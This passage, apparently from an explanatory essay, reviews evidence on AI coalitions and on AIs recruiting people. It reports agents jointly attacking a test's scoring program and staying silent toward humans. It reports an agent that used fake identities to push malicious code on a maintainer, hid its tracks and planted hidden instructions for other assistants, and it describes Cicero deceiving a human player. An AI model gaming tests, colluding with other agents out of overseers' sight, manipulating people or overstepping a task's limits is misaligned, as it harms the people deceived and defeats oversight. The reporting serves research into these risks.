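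Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined quickly.

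The agents cooperated even when it put them at a disadvantage. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test so that others could learn from the results. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their working budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that the information would save hundreds and asked it to keep its commitment, and the reluctant agent decided in its reasoning to go ahead. METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and only a few explicit exchanges of favours.

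METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Of these, 97 wanted information about the test's scoring program or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. A shared goal can explain most of this without any general loyalty among AIs.

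No agent in the group told anyone outside it about the attack, although a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered telling a human what the others were doing. One agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Others also recognised that it was outside their task but joined anyway.

This silence is relevant to the hope that one AI would expose a conspiracy by the rest. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance of complete silence would have been about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was far smaller or their decisions were not independent. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single internal OpenAI model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unsurprising that they decided alike, which fits Ruthenis's argument about AIs that reason alike. But nobody had offered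 these agents a reward for informing on the others, and some saw no easy way to reach a human.

The incident also produced a little evidence about trust between AIs. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, so readers could check that they came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature proves only who sent a promise, and two AI factions with conflicting goals would also need some assurance that the sender would keep it.

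There are other reasons for caution. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so the agents may have read requests on the board as instructions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Above all, the agents were trying to pass a test, had no rival group of AIs to fight, and rarely wrote about deceiving people.

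The agents also didn't try hard to bring humans in. One found that it could send email and considered politely asking a researcher for access to a dataset. It asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the plan after one vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

### Fake identities and a maintainer who refused

An agent in a British government test later the same month did try to manipulate people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on cybersecurity exercises, with 122 attempts in all. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across 10 of the attempts, in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

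In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose changes to the project, but only its maintainers can approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

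The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access, as a capable human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could succeed only by going outside the exercise, but agents also misbehaved in some attempts they could have solved as intended. It is still unclear how far the agent understood that the people were real. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, so the incident shows that an agent may manipulate people when that looks useful for a task.

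This agent hid what it was and tried to get a person to act without knowing whom he or she was helping. Even if it had succeeded, the person would not have been an ally, because an ally chooses a side. The attempt failed, at least in this case.

In this test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. But an agent also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI assistants to carry out. It was willing to use an AI as a tool, much as it used the maintainer, which counts against the idea that AIs would side with each other simply because they are AIs.

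### Persuasion in the open

AI systems do better when they argue openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds, and rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

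The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written in their place.

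| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against a slowed-down AI | 9.7 | 0.0 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won by supplying more information faster. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the coached debaters matched it (last row). The final experiment measured donations instead of opinions, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children.

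This is strong evidence that an AI can change what people think and persuade them to give small sums of money. An AI faction with this ability, competing for human allies, would not have to rely on offering a good bargain. But the researchers told the AIs what to argue for, so the experiments do not show that an AI would campaign for itself. Agreeing with a policy or giving to a well-known charity is also much easier than joining an AI against one's own government. And each person heard from only one persuader. If two rival AI factions were both this persuasive, their efforts might partly cancel out, or they might divide the public between them.

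### People who take an AI's side

Some people have already campaigned for a particular AI model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users protested online, and some described the old model as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users campaigned again when the company announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew it in February, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

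The campaign to bring back GPT-4o shows that people can become attached to one AI and dislike its replacement, and that their attachment can change a company's decision for a while. It is weaker evidence that AIs would recruit people, because GPT-4o did not organise the protests and many users may just have wanted a familiar product back. The dispute was between customers and a company, and GPT-5 was not deliberately competing for their loyalty.

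In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and he invited a lawyer to represent it. Google said the evidence did not support his claim, and it fired him. This is a single case, and LaMDA had no plan that he was helping to carry out, but he did put what he took to be an AI's interests above his employer's.

Surveys suggest that many people hold views like his. In a 2023 survey of American adults by Anthis and colleagues, one in five said that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. If AIs asked for rights, as Barnett expects, the public would probably be divided, which would make it hard for humans to act as one party. Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, though, and many of these people might not make one for an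 AI.

A laboratory experiment is closer to a mixed coalition. In 2017 Marlena Fraune and two colleagues put 102 people into competing teams of humans and robots. Participants generally favoured humans over robots and their own team over the other, but the team mattered more, so they treated robots on their own side better than humans on the opposing side. However, the researchers assigned the teams, and little was at stake for the participants in the game. The robots were simple machines that did nothing to win the participants' support.

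The AI program Cicero had to win people's support, though only in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time. Meta, the owner of Facebook, entered Cicero in 40 online games against people in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Park, Goldstein and colleagues later described a game in which Cicero, playing France, negotiated a joint attack on England with the human playing Germany while promising to protect England.

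Cicero had no AI rival in those games, and none of the other incidents and experiments involved one group of AIs recruiting humans against another. There appears to be no published case of this. Researchers could test for it by having several AIs and several people play the same game of Diplomacy and recording whether the weaker AIs chose human partners, but the AIs would have much less at stake than a faction fighting for its survival.
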